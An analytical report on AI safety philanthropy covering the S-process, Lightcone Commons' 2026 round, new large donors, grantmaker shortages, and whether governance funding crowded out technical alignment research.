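Suppose Ana has $300,000 to give and trusts an evaluator who would fund a theorist up to $100,000 and then an interpretability team. Ben has $100,000 and trusts a different evaluator, who would fund the same theorist up to $140,000 and then a training course. Both funders want the theorist to have the first $100,000, so Ana pays $75,000 of it and Ben pays $25,000. Ben pays the next $40,000 alone. Ana's remaining $225,000 goes to the interpretability team, and Ben's remaining $35,000 goes to the course.

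Without this rule, Ana and Ben would each do better by letting the other pay first.

| | Theorist | Interpretability team | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gives first | $140,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| Ben gives first | $100,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| They split the bill | $140,000 | $225,000 | $35,000 |

If Ana gives first, she pays the theorist's whole first $100,000, and Ben has more left for the course. If Ben gives first, he spends everything on the theorist, and Ana can put all her money into interpretability. Lightcone Commons gives this as a reason why donors to nonprofits prefer to give last, which delays the theorist's funding.

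The S-process also suits unusual research, because no evaluator or funder can veto another's choice. A theorist needs only one evaluator who values the work and one funder who trusts that evaluator. At the LTFF, low scores from other managers could pull a project's average below the funding threshold. But the S-process won't help either if none of the evaluators understands the theory.

Funders pay 5 percent on top of their grants, 3 percent to the platform and 2 percent to the evaluators. Ana and Ben would together pay another $20,000.

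### Lightcone Commons' first round

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Two anonymous donors were expected to give at least $5 million between them. The LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned to give about $2 million each, and two smaller donors brought the tentative total to about $24.3 million.

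Lightcone Commons is a new way to apply for money, but most of its money came from donors who had supported the field for years. Tallinn and Moskovitz account for about 62 percent of it, and the LTFF's share was money it already had. The anonymous donors may be the exception.

Applications closed in late August 2026, and Habryka planned to announce recommendations around 23 October. By mid-November the grants were decided, and Lightcone Commons had published a report on the round. The July figures are only what the funders intended to give, since they could change their budgets or leave until the round closed. They then had two months to pay, so some of the money may not have reached recipients by early December. Habryka reserved no share for technical or theoretical research and left that choice to the evaluators and funders. He said that most of Tallinn's past giving had gone to aligning,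 controlling or otherwise shaping very capable AI systems.

The confirmed evaluators included Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had lost confidence in agent foundations at MIRI, and Parikh and Habryka, who had backed Kosoy's work at the LTFF. A theorist might therefore find a sympathetic evaluator, but this was not guaranteed.

Applicants must describe their project, the people involved, how they would use the money and some practical details. They don't need a charity or an employer. The platform also imported recent applications to the LTFF and Manifund, so some people could enter the round without writing a new proposal. Some funders specialise by subject. Ought, which had received the Future Fund's largest technical grant, sponsors an Epistemics Fund. Proposals to this fund will also enter the ordinary round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

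One reader of Habryka's announcement worried that people would wait two to five months for a decision. Habryka replied that after the first round, the wait should average about two months. He hoped to move to monthly rounds in 2027 and answer in two to three weeks. He also planned to let chosen people make direct grants between rounds. If one of them gave a project $10,000 and the next round allocated it $50,000, $10,000 of that would refill the grantor's budget and the project would receive the other $40,000. The grantor would lose money only if the round didn't support the project.

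Habryka wants most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks. Faster payment would let someone living on six-month stipends finish most of a project before asking for more, which could matter as much as a larger grant. But direct grants were limited in the first round, and the faster schedule was still a plan.

Habryka warned that sending grants to India or Russia was close to impossible. A reader in India suggested paying for research as a service under a contract instead, and Habryka promised to look into it.

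### Larger donors and what they had actually given

The biggest increases in 2026 came from donors who usually support organisations.

| Donor | Given or directed in 2025 | In 2026, by about midyear | Plan or estimate for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | More than $60m | About $177m | About $350m (estimate) |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30m | | $100m (plan) |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing for AI safety | $130m in grants announced | About $250m for AI safety (estimate) |

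Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, so most of its total is their money. The $350 million estimate assumes that Longview kept up its pace from the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, planned to give $1 billion to all causes in 2026. The $250 million is a guess at how much of this would go to AI safety.

Much of this money was also for work other than technical alignment. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates on misuse, cooperation between AI systems and the welfare of AI systems. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals run with Macroscopic in autumn 2026, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make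 AI safer. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. The call suited governance researchers, but not individuals seeking small grants for technical work.

Employees of AI companies could eventually give far more. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving's Luke Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years, partly as investments. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave at $40 billion a year, about 40 times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026, and reported that it depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic had gone public by late November, which makes it easier for employees to sell shares, but they still have to decide whether to give the money away and to what.

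Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has evaluated grants for SFF four times, expected many of these donors to be too busy to choose projects themselves. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he predicted that by default they would favour safe, easily understood choices and cautious intermediaries, and miss small or strange projects. If so, the field's income could multiply without much of it reaching independent theorists.

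The money also depends heavily on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on his draft reported getting an estimate of 10 percent from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily exposed too, so the older donors might have less to give at the same time as the new ones. Another commenter thought this might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. The crash was hypothetical, but FTX had already shown the risk of planning careers around a forecast of tens of billions of dollars.

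### A shortage of money or of grantmakers?

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser mainly argued that people who could find and check projects had become scarcer than money. He expected a new grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI teams to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that if the funder hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

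Julian Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, agreed with him based on experience. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated AI safety grants full-time. If they handled $1 billion a year between them, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. He had spent only 20 minutes estimating the number of people, so his firsthand account of the work is better evidence. He had regularly seen proposals that were probably good enough get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them.

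One reader of Muehlhauser's post, who had sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, was not convinced. The reader named five groups that could each absorb another $10 million: Palisade Research, Apollo Research, METR, MATS and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. Granting this $50 million would take little investigation. SFF's part-time evaluators already moved millions of dollars to such groups after a month or two of work, and the reader asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if this did good.

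Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good group might still lack money. It might want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, or its next project might fall below the funding bar. It might have found a use for more money since its last grant, or be waiting for someone to investigate a renewal. More grantmakers would fix the delays in investigating new needs and renewals, but they wouldn't make a project more cost-effective or help a group that wants other donors. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the past year.

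The shortage of staff also depends on how a funder uses them. Muehlhauser expected new hires on his team to spend most of their time on strategy and on finding founders for organisations that didn't exist yet, which is slow work. Coefficient Giving had closed its public call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff for this work. One critic preferred funding ordinary training and recruitment unless there was good evidence that grantmakers could create successful organisations in this way. Coefficient Giving has some evidence, such as Theorem, which grew out of a request for $10,000, but we can't tell from a few successes how often such efforts fail.

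The funder also chooses its hiring standard. More than 1,500 people applied for the roles Muehlhauser advertised, which made some rejected applicants doubt that grantmakers were scarce. Muehlhauser replied that some generalist jobs suited recent graduates, but that he had too few experienced managers to supervise them. The funder often hired fewer people than planned because too few candidates met its standard. Someone unsuited to a job that controls $30 million may still be able to judge a $30,000 project. One reader suggested letting more people start with very small grants and giving larger budgets to those who did well.

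The evidence supports Muehlhauser on new organisations and complicated proposals, which need a lot of work before they can receive money. His case is weaker for established groups, which could have used more money immediately if the funder had lowered its standards or done less checking.

### How a good applicant can still get nothing

A grantmaker who awards $30 million in 1,800 working hours averages almost $17,000 an hour. At that rate, the grantmaker would have less than two and a half hours to read and check an application for a $40,000 stipend and pay it. Coefficient Giving therefore has good reason to spend its staff's time on larger projects, even if a stipend would do more good per dollar.

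A fund could pay for 250 six-month stipends with $10 million, only about 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026. The difficulty is finding someone to evaluate 250 people and handle the payments, and the funds willing to do this have much smaller budgets.

Part-time evaluators are short of time too. Mowshowitz reported that each evaluator in SFF's 2026 round had more than 200 applications to assess, and SFF treats the job as 30 hours of work. That leaves less than nine minutes per application, not counting meetings. He spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. Lightcone Commons dropped SFF's requirement that evaluators look at every application because it made this problem worse. Habryka told Lightcone Commons evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of work at the start and 20 to 30 hours in each later round. They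 can stick to subjects they know, which should improve their reading of each proposal, but proposals in unpopular subjects may go unread.

Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a small-grants programme open to many subjects besides AI funded 42 of 654 applications, or 6 percent. The organiser turned down some good ideas because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth, some because of conflicts of interest, and some for lack of money. Rejected applicants could not easily tell which reason applied to them.

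Small grants can have large effects later. Hazell quotes Alexander Berger on a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a side project by Stanford students that became MATS. Its first programme had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Grantmakers tend to remember the grants that worked, so this example can't show the average return on small grants, but it does show why a funder that supports only established organisations might later run out of good ones.

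Regranting and direct grants could get money to such projects faster, but they bring back some of the risks of 2022. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) sensed that the field was returning to "freewheeling regranting" and asked what Lightcone Commons could do to make regranting go better this time. The platform bars funders who break a promise to pay and tries to find replacements. This protects people in the middle of a round, but funders can leave before the next one, so a researcher who gives up a job for a six-month grant still can't count on a second grant.

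## Did the growth of governance cause the losses?

Crowding out happens when one kind of work loses money or people to another. It is an obvious possible cause here because AI governance grew in the same years that small grants ran short and MIRI closed its agent foundations team, but the timing alone is weak evidence. The right comparison is between what alignment research received and what it would have received if governance had stayed at its 2022 size.

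Suppose a foundation gives $60 million to technical research and $20 million to governance in one year, then $40 million and $60 million in the next. Whether governance caused the $20 million fall in technical funding depends on what the foundation would otherwise have done with the money. If its technical staff found only $40 million of proposals they thought good enough, alignment researchers would have received the same $40 million without the governance programme, and the rest would have gone unspent. If the staff turned away another $10 million of good proposals because the budget had run out, governance may have cost alignment research up to $10 million. So the first thing to look for is good technical proposals that a funder rejected for lack of money while it was spending more on governance.

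Governance can also draw researchers away from alignment. A researcher who takes a policy job is a loss to alignment only if they would otherwise have stayed in it, rather than joining an AI company or leaving the field. The evidence would be named researchers who moved, or technical posts that stayed empty because the candidates had gone into policy. Attention, which includes managers' and grantmakers' time and donors' willingness to defend unusual grants, is harder to measure. The best evidence for it is what people have said about their own decisions.

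### Grants by year

The figures for governance grants are much worse than those for technical grants, and subtracting one published total from another doesn't give a reliable amount. For 2023, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts $46 million from Open Philanthropy for all of AI safety, while Barnes counts $43.4 million for technical work, excluding evaluations. That leaves $2.6 million for governance and evaluations together, but Open Philanthropy gave $6.9 million that year to Epoch alone, which tracks and forecasts AI progress.

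The figures for 2025 are even less consistent. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building, but Manifund found only $324.3 million in the public database for the funder's whole AI fund. Subtracting the first figure from the second would give a negative amount for governance.

The most direct figure comes from Jason Green-Lowe, a critic of Open Philanthropy who ran a lobbying group it had declined to fund. He wrote in June 2025 that Open Philanthropy gave more than $100 million a year to AI governance. The figure is round, and a high figure helped his argument that the funder could afford more staff to assess grants.

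| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical without evaluations | | $62.1m | $43.4m | about $25m | |
| Open Philanthropy, technical with evaluations | | | | $40m to $50m | $157m |
| Open Philanthropy, governance | | | | | over $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all causes | $19.6m | $22.4m | $31.7m | $19.9m | $34.3m |

The first row combines Barnes's figures for 2022 and 2023 with the remainder of Berger's total for 2024, so the decline it shows is approximate. The first three figures in the last row come from Longterm Wiki, and the fourth comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

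These totals for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) don't separate technical work from governance. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 organisations in that year's round using their websites, and put 86 percent of the money, about $29.5 million for both kinds of work combined, under AI.

In 2023 Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main funder, updated his priorities, and the changes seemed to favour governance. SFF's total funding rose by $9.3 million that year, so it could have funded more governance work without cutting anything. In 2024 the total fell by 37 percent. If governance groups kept their grants that year, technical groups must have lost some of theirs, but the smaller budget would have been the main reason.

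*Open Philanthropy's AI grants* extended the trend in the funder's past yearly AI totals to get a rough baseline of $105 million for 2025, covering technical and governance work together. The funder's technical grants alone came to $157 million that year. Alignment research and evaluations therefore received about 50% more than they would have on the old trend, even if governance had received nothing.

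The picture for 2024 is less clear. The same trend implies a little over $90 million for all AI work, and technical grants came to about half of that. The loss in 2024 is therefore large if technical research would otherwise have received 80 percent of the AI budget, but zero if it would have received half. The trend explains only 40 percent of the variation in the yearly totals, so it can't settle whether technical research lost funding that year.

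### Where evaluations belong

The size of any shift towards governance depends heavily on whether one counts evaluations as technical research or as governance. Suppose Open Philanthropy spent $25 million on agent benchmarks in 2024, $25 million on other technical research and $100 million on governance. The last column uses the two conflicting figures for technical grants in 2022, Barnes's $62.1 million and Cotra's $25 million.

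| Evaluations count as | Technical | Governance | Governance dollars per technical dollar | Change in technical grants since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | $50m | $100m | 2 | Down 19% or up 100% |
| Governance | $25m | $125m | 5 | Down 60% or no change |
| A separate category | $25m | $100m | 4 | Down 60% or no change |

The percentages are approximate because Barnes left evaluations out of the 2022 figure and Cotra may have included some. Even so, the same grants can support a claim that technical funding doubled or that it fell by more than half.

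Evaluations are best counted separately from technical research and governance when judging whether one crowded out the other. Counting them as technical research can hide a loss of money for alignment methods, while counting them as governance wrongly suggests that policy staff took the money. Open Philanthropy's technical team chose the benchmark grants and paid for them from the technical budget.

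The benchmarks probably took some of the team's very scarce time away from other research. They are less likely to have taken money away from it. The funder later thought it had spent too little, so it is unlikely to have needed to cancel a good alignment grant to pay for a benchmark.

### How many people worked in each field

The usual headcounts, which suggest that governance grew fivefold between 2022 and 2025 while technical work doubled, compare different lists of organisations. The 2025 list gives each organisation's founding year, any year of closure, and one estimate of its size. Adding up the estimated sizes of the organisations that existed in each year gives a series based on a single method, with each organisation's size held constant.

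| End of year | Technical | Of whom at evaluations organisations | Governance and other non-technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 260 | 0 | 250 |
| 2022 | 410 | 0 | 290 |
| 2023 | 540 | 100 | 380 |
| 2024 | 600 | 100 | 480 |
| 2025 (to September) | 620 | 100 | 490 |

By this method, governance staff increased by about two-thirds after 2022 and technical staff by about half. Holding each organisation's size fixed understates growth, because most organisations hired people after they opened. The true increase in governance staff is therefore probably between two-thirds and fivefold, and the lower end of that range is much lower than the usual figures.

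The 100 people in the middle column work at METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). If they count as governance staff, governance becomes the larger field in 2025, with about 590 people against 520.

Individual entries can be quite inaccurate. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought it had about 18 technical staff, but the list gives 10. The list may overcount the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, where someone said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed worked on the most powerful AI systems. The list also includes Apart Research twice.

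Of the roughly 195 governance posts that the list adds after 2022, 85 are at the European AI Office, UK AISI and its American counterpart, which are all funded by taxpayers. If governments had never opened these offices, the money for those salaries would not have gone to technical alignment researchers.

UK AISI brought money into alignment through the Alignment Project. Economists call it crowding in when the growth of one activity attracts resources to another. Probably no one would have organised the programme if the British government had taken no interest in AI governance.

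### Who moved

Some technical researchers did move into governance. Paul Christiano went to the US AI Safety Institute, David Krueger advised the British taskforce, and Peter Barnett worked on MIRI's technical governance team.

People also moved back, as Christiano and Geoffrey Irving did when they left government. These researchers are well known, so losing them may have mattered more than losing the same number of others, especially to the junior researchers they could have supervised. But these cases are too few to explain a shortage of jobs or grants, and a researcher who moves into policy also leaves a post or grant for somebody else.

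When MIRI moved from technical research to advocacy, its agent foundations team left to work independently, so most of the people stayed in their field. The headcount makes this look like a clear transfer between the fields because it lists MIRI with ten technical staff until 2024 and five advocacy staff from then on. The number of people it places in agent foundations organisations fell from 18 to 8 when MIRI's technical entry closed, while the technical total kept rising.

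### Choices made by managers and donors

The best evidence that governance work crowded out technical research concerns leaders' attention. MIRI closed its theory team within six months of making policy and communications its top priority. Leaders can supervise only a limited number of projects, and MIRI's leaders had lost faith in the theory work.

A second case is Ajeya Cotra's move in 2024 from making technical grants to tracking AI capabilities. Her new work was closer to strategy than to governance, but the move had the same effect on technical grants.

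Dustin Moskovitz's worry that unusual grants could reduce his political influence suggests a less obvious way that governance work could discourage technical grants. A donor who stays out of politics has little influence to lose by funding decision theory. Once the donor is also trying to affect legislation, even a small grant can hurt that effort if it invites ridicule.

Manifund reports that since October 2026 Coefficient Giving has by default given away its stakes in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in, to keep its AI policy funding independent of any financial interest in them. This safeguard takes no money from alignment research, because the equity goes to a malaria charity and the companies keep the investment.

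Moskovitz's foundation also stepped back from some right-of-centre AI policy groups, which limits the argument about reputation. If protecting political influence had simply meant favouring governance over theory, those groups should have kept the foundation's support.

### The lobbyists' complaint

People who lobbied for AI laws thought they were the ones short of money. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts that Jason Green-Lowe published in 2025, argues that funders had paid for far too much governance research and far too little advocacy. Green-Lowe was the executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which tried to persuade the US Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. In the first post, Green-Lowe appealed for donations and warned that CAIP would have to shut down unless it found more money within 30 days.

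CAIP didn't find enough funding. By the last post, in June 2025, it could no longer pay any staff and had ceased operations, though Green-Lowe kept the legal entity and the website in case funding came later.

Green-Lowe estimated that AI governance in the United States had three researchers for every advocate. The fifth post lists eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had drafted as bills or promoted to legislators. He thought another paper would do little good while these went unused. He blamed the backgrounds of grantmakers, who had mostly been researchers themselves, and their habit of judging proposals without written scoring rules.

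A reader objected to the idea that orphaned policies were a failure, arguing that a healthy field should propose many more policies than it drafts because many promising proposals turn out to be harmful or impractical. That is a fair reply to the list, since all eleven unused ideas could have deserved no further work. It doesn't answer the broader point that even the best idea needs someone to take it to Congress.

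Funders had reasons for caution about lobbying. A bad law is hard to repeal, and a clumsy campaign can turn AI safety into a partisan issue. Some also worried about crowding out within governance, because advocates could use up legislators' limited time and leave less for better advocates. American tax law also put groups like CAIP at a disadvantage. They can lobby freely, but their donors can't deduct gifts, and many foundations can't fund them at all.

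CAIP's closure also had internal causes. A former employee wrote that it hired too quickly, put people in roles that didn't suit them, and lost two early members over disagreements about strategy. Open Philanthropy told CAIP that it doubted the group's political skill. The employee still thought lobbying was badly underfunded and guessed that it received about 2.5 percent of all AI safety money, or $20 million a year. That guess is based mostly on public grant lists, and funders may be especially reluctant to publish political grants.

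CAIP, a governance advocate, had troubles that looked a lot like those of a small theory group. It depended on a few funders, was held to an unusually high standard, and thought the people judging its work didn't understand it. If governance as a whole had been taking money from alignment, its advocates should have found money easily. SFF, which supported several theorists, had also backed CAIP more than once.

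In Berger's account of 2024, the governor of California vetoed a major AI safety bill, and a well-organised lobby against safety rules had appeared. Governance work was having a disappointing year at the same time as technical grants were low, so one did not simply gain as the other lost.

### Six possible causes

The growth of governance is one of six explanations for the losses. The explanations differ on when the losses should begin and who should suffer most.

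| Possible cause | When losses should begin | Who should lose most |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of governance | From 2023, as policy work expands | Technical groups that share a funder or a manager with governance work |
| A lost donor | At once, in November 2022 | Anyone living on small or recent grants, in either field |
| Slow hiring by funders | From 2021, when grantmakers leave, until replacements arrive | New groups and work that few grantmakers can judge |
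| Disappointing results | Whenever a funder or manager reviews past work | Particular lines of research, even where money is available |
| More applicants | As training programmes expand | Newcomers just below the bar, even if total funding rises |
| Recruitment by AI companies | Gradually, as pay and demand rise | Universities and nonprofits that lose senior people |

The loss of FTX best explains the shortage of small grants. The shortage's timing matches FTX's collapse, and it hit individuals in every field the Future Fund had supported. But the collapse doesn't explain why MIRI, which still had ample reserves, closed its team.

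Slow hiring best explains Open Philanthropy's low technical grantmaking in 2023 and 2024. Berger reports that the funder's total staff grew from just over 100 to nearly 150 during 2024, but its search for a senior technical grantmaker failed. Governance does not seem to have taken staff from technical work, because Cotra said in 2023 that the governance, technical and field-building teams were all short of people. Technical grants increased when the technical team finally grew.

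Disappointment did the most damage to agent foundations. MIRI closed its team out of disappointment when money was available, and Berger gave disappointment as one of his two main reasons for the slow growth of technical grants. But several theorists found other funders who liked their work, so disappointment can't explain what happened to theorists in general.

The rise in applicants made every other problem worse. With more people applying, a fund could have an ordinary year by its own standards and still turn away people it would have accepted in 2021. But the rise alone would have affected existing grantees only if funders decided that the newcomers were better.

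Recruitment by AI companies probably did more harm by drawing people away than through any effect on grants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated median salaries of $200,000 at DeepMind, $290,000 at OpenAI and $360,000 at Anthropic, when a typical small grant paid $80,000 a year. The companies also competed for beginners. According to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, the Anthropic Fellows programme, which trains new safety researchers, pays $2,100 a week ($54,600 over six months) and has led to full-time jobs for over 40 percent of its fellows.

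Small grantmakers received more applications, so companies had not simply hired away the independent researchers. Company recruitment explains the loss of senior people much better. Professors left university groups, and the few people who could have judged technical grants or led a new organisation had far better-paid offers, which contributed to slow hiring at funders. Because some of those who left continued their alignment research inside companies, the total amount of research fell less than grant records suggest.

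Governance projects competed directly with alignment research inside small funds with fixed budgets. The Lightspeed round of 2023 gave $404,200 to a project on AI safety litigation, enough for ten six-month stipends of $40,000, and left some good applications unfunded. The big funders made larger governance grants, but these probably displaced less alignment research. For example, Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation $6 million for its centre on technology and security policy. That would have paid for 150 stipends, but Open Philanthropy had nobody free to assess 150 individuals, and its governance team would not have been responsible for assessing them.

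The mid-2023 funding gaps at the Long-Term Future Fund and Lightspeed totaled at most about $14 million, a figure that counts some applicants twice and includes applications for governance or other risks. So even if governance had caused this whole shortage of small grants, which the FTX collapse makes very unlikely, alignment research would have lost less than $14 million from it.

Governance most plausibly made a difference at MIRI, but even there the effect was probably small, since the cutbacks began before the turn to policy. Without the new strategy, MIRI's leaders might have kept the agent foundations team for another year or two because they had no better use for the money, even though they no longer expected the research to work in time.
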